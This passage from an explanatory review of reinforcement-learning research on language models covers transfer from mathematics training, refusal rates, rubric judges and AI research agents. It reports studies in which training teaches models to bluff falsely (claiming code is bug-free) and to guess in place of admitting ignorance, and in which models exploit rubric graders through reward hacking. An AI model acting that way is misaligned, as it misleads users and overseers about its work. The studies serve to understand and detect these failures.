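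A third reply is that a model might improve without new data by noticing contradictions in its beliefs, as people do, if it corrected mistakes more often than it introduced them. This improvement has a limit. If each round of reflection corrects 30% of the model's wrong beliefs and makes 10% of its right ones wrong, the share of right beliefs settles at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. A model that starts at 50% would rise towards that level, and one that starts at 90% would fall towards it. The share can settle above 75% only if the model's judgement also improves.

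Reed wrote that he had seen no compelling evidence of broad generalisation from reinforcement learning. Controlled experiments have found some evidence of it, though mostly over short training runs.

### Mathematics training and other skills

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other domains. Training method predicted transfer better than model size or design did. Gains from RL transferred more than gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions.

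The team then compared the methods directly by training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on only mathematics problems. One copy was trained by RL, with a reward for correct final answers. Two others were trained to imitate a larger model's solutions, one set written with its extended "thinking" mode on and the other with it off. Both sets included only solutions that reached the right answer.

| Score (%) | Base model | RL | Imitation, thinking on | Imitation, thinking off |
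|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| Recognising made-up content (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

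The last four tests need little reasoning. On average, RL raised their scores from 45.7% to 53.2%, while imitation lowered them to 21.1% or 29.0%. So RL training on verified mathematics did not damage the model's other skills.

The evidence that RL improved those skills is weaker. More than half of the average gain comes from CoQA, where the base model scored only 10%, possibly because it often answered in the wrong format. On the other three tests, the average gain is four points. Huan and colleagues also measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the RL model, this ratio is 29% across the four tests, but it would be under 5% without CoQA.

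The difference between the methods probably comes from how much each one changes the model. The RL copy's word probabilities stayed much closer to the base model's than the imitation copy's did. RL mostly raised the probabilities of connecting words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed the probabilities of many words unrelated to the problem. Fine-tuning a model in a loop on its own accepted answers might do less damage than imitating another model, because the model was already likely to produce those answers, but Huan and colleagues did not test this.

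All of these tests have known answers, so they cannot show whether a model has become better at writing or giving advice.

### From mathematics to conversation

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to open-ended conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same optimiser, and varied the prompts and the reward separately. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions (mostly about science) or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from checking the final answer or from a reward model that never saw the correct answers.

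| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
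| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The conversation figures are win rates, based on how often another language model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a reference model.

Training on mathematics, with no chat prompts, raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%, so some skill or habit transferred. But training directly on chat produced a win rate about twice as high. More checkable data did not bring the win rate near that level, since General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, reached only 30.3%.

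Chat training, in turn, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did, and 1,000 chat prompts were enough for most of that gain. Both kinds of training may therefore mainly bring out skills the base model already had, as the earlier experiments with random rewards suggest. If so, these short runs are weak evidence about a loop that trains long enough to build new skills.

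Yin and colleagues used no human judges for the conversations, and a reward model and an AI judge may reward the same qualities. They checked for this with a second AI judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its win rates were much lower, at 8.9% for mathematics training and 21.9% for chat training, but the order was the same. The gap also remained on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting. The tests covered only single replies, so they do not show how the models would handle a long project.

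Developers can train on both kinds of task instead of relying on transfer. A model trained first on mathematics with an answer check, then on chat with a reward model, scored 83.2% on MATH500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. However, the chat stage depends on a learned measure, which can be overoptimised.

### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

Most answer checks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model with even a 5% chance of guessing right does better by guessing. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 40 right, then after training answers all 100 and gets 50 right. Its score has risen by 10 points, but its wrong answers have risen from 10 to 50.

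*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, reports that refusal rates often fall sharply after RLVR. DeepSeek-R1 declined far fewer factual questions than DeepSeek-V3 and answered the additional questions with modest accuracy. But on the questions both models tried, R1's stated confidence matched its accuracy better than V3's did, so the evidence on honesty is mixed.

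Studies also disagree about whether such training makes models invent more facts. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites one study in which models invented fewer facts when developers used supervised fine-tuning before RLVR, and more when they used either method alone. It cites another in which RL often made models invent more facts even after fine-tuning.

Penalizing wrong answers can make it worthwhile for a model to admit ignorance. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ, and "I don't know" scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when p > λ(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. With λ = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

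### When a reward teaches bluffing

Open-ended work often involves claims that are easier to make than to check, such as "I found no bugs". Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when training teaches a model to make such claims falsely. In one of their tasks, a model reads a Python function and answers either CORRECT or BUGGY. If it answers BUGGY, it must also give an input on which the function fails. A program checks that input, and the model earns r if it is valid. CORRECT always earns b, even when the function is buggy, because no test can confirm that a function is correct.

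If an honest attempt earns a reward r when it succeeds, and succeeds with probability p, it earns pr on average. A bluff earns b. The simplest prediction is that training favours honesty when pr is greater than b. With r = 1, p = 0.7 and b = 0.8, the honest attempt earns 0.7 on average and the bluff earns 0.8, so training would push the model towards bluffing.

Rewarding CORRECT on programs that really are correct adds to this push, because it also makes the model more likely to answer CORRECT on buggy ones. To first order, a training step increases honesty when p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ is the strength of this added push and p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both answers. For the two code models, 1 + κ was about 2 at the start, so in runs with pr/b at 1.25, honesty fell almost to zero before it began to recover.

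Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simple prediction in seven settings, using logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as 20% honesty or less. In the mathematics setting, collapse meant falsely claiming not to know. Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the model got better at honest attempts before bluffing became dominant. On one set of puzzles, with pr/b at 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%.

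That recovery depended on the checker. A control replaced the checker with a lottery that initially gave honest attempts the same average reward, but did not depend on whether they were valid. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed. An exact check therefore helps even when it covers only one of the two answers, because it rewards the model for improving at the honest one.

Raising the reward for honest attempts did not always help. At pr/b = 3, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74%. Training on buggy programs had made them more likely to answer BUGGY in general, even when the program was correct.

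The models that collapsed on the simpler logic puzzles still encoded the difference between true and false claims. A simple classifier fitted to their internal activity before RL could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart after the collapse. The models had up to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. The experiments measured bluffing only on the task that rewarded it, so they do not show whether a model that learns to bluff about code will also bluff when it gives medical advice.

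### Rubrics in place of answer checks

Where no program can check an answer, developers can break quality into a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model judge each one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. If w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

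r = Σwc / Σw

An answer that meets criteria weighted 1.0 and 0.3 but misses one weighted 0.7 scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65.

The best results came from having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score. Compared with using a judge that had no rubric, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score, in relative terms, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench gain is less certain because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but better evidence, since those questions have fixed answers.

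In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had three stronger models grade the same answers. At each checkpoint, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by GPT-4o-mini that all three stronger models rejected. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. This overoptimisation is much like that in the reward-model experiments of 2022.

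Many of the false credits went to partial answers. For instance, if a criterion asks for a drug's dose and side effects, the judge might accept an answer that gives only the dose. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a judge gives high marks for generic safety advice even when the answer contains none of the required content.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus random noise plus bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. As with other checkers, the bias is the part that training can exploit. One way to detect this is to grade with a second, stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does so every 20 steps and treats a widening gap between the two scores as the warning sign. The size of the gap matters less, because one judge may be consistently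 stricter than the other.

When Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of new credits that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. But the answers got worse in other ways. On the medical questions, the three panel judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not.

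The rubrics explain much of this reversal. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% on errors or faults to avoid. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. A formal proof of the wrong theorem likewise meets a specification that doesn't capture what was intended. Writing a complete specification is harder in open-ended work, since nobody can list every way medical advice might mislead.

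The size of the decline is uncertain because each setup had only one training run and the judges that preferred the original answers were also language models. The trained model did better on science questions, where it won 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults or updating the rubric as the model changes, but they tested neither.

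### Research questions without a checker

AI agents have beaten human experts at some research tasks with an automatic score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested them on questions with no such score. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper on each question as conference reviewers would.

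The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their papers did not meet their own standard for success.

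The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts. In dozens of rounds, the reviews never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the problems the human authors later raised. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. A better judge alone would not have fixed these papers, because the agents made poor use of criticism that was already largely right.

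The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also spent months on work that the agents had to finish in six days, and no human team attempted it under the same limits. Blind peer review would remove some of the bias, but it is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

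Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes the original software less likely to be the cause. The results fit Reed's claim that skill needs practice, but they don't test it, because nobody trained an agent on open-ended research to see whether it improved. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models.
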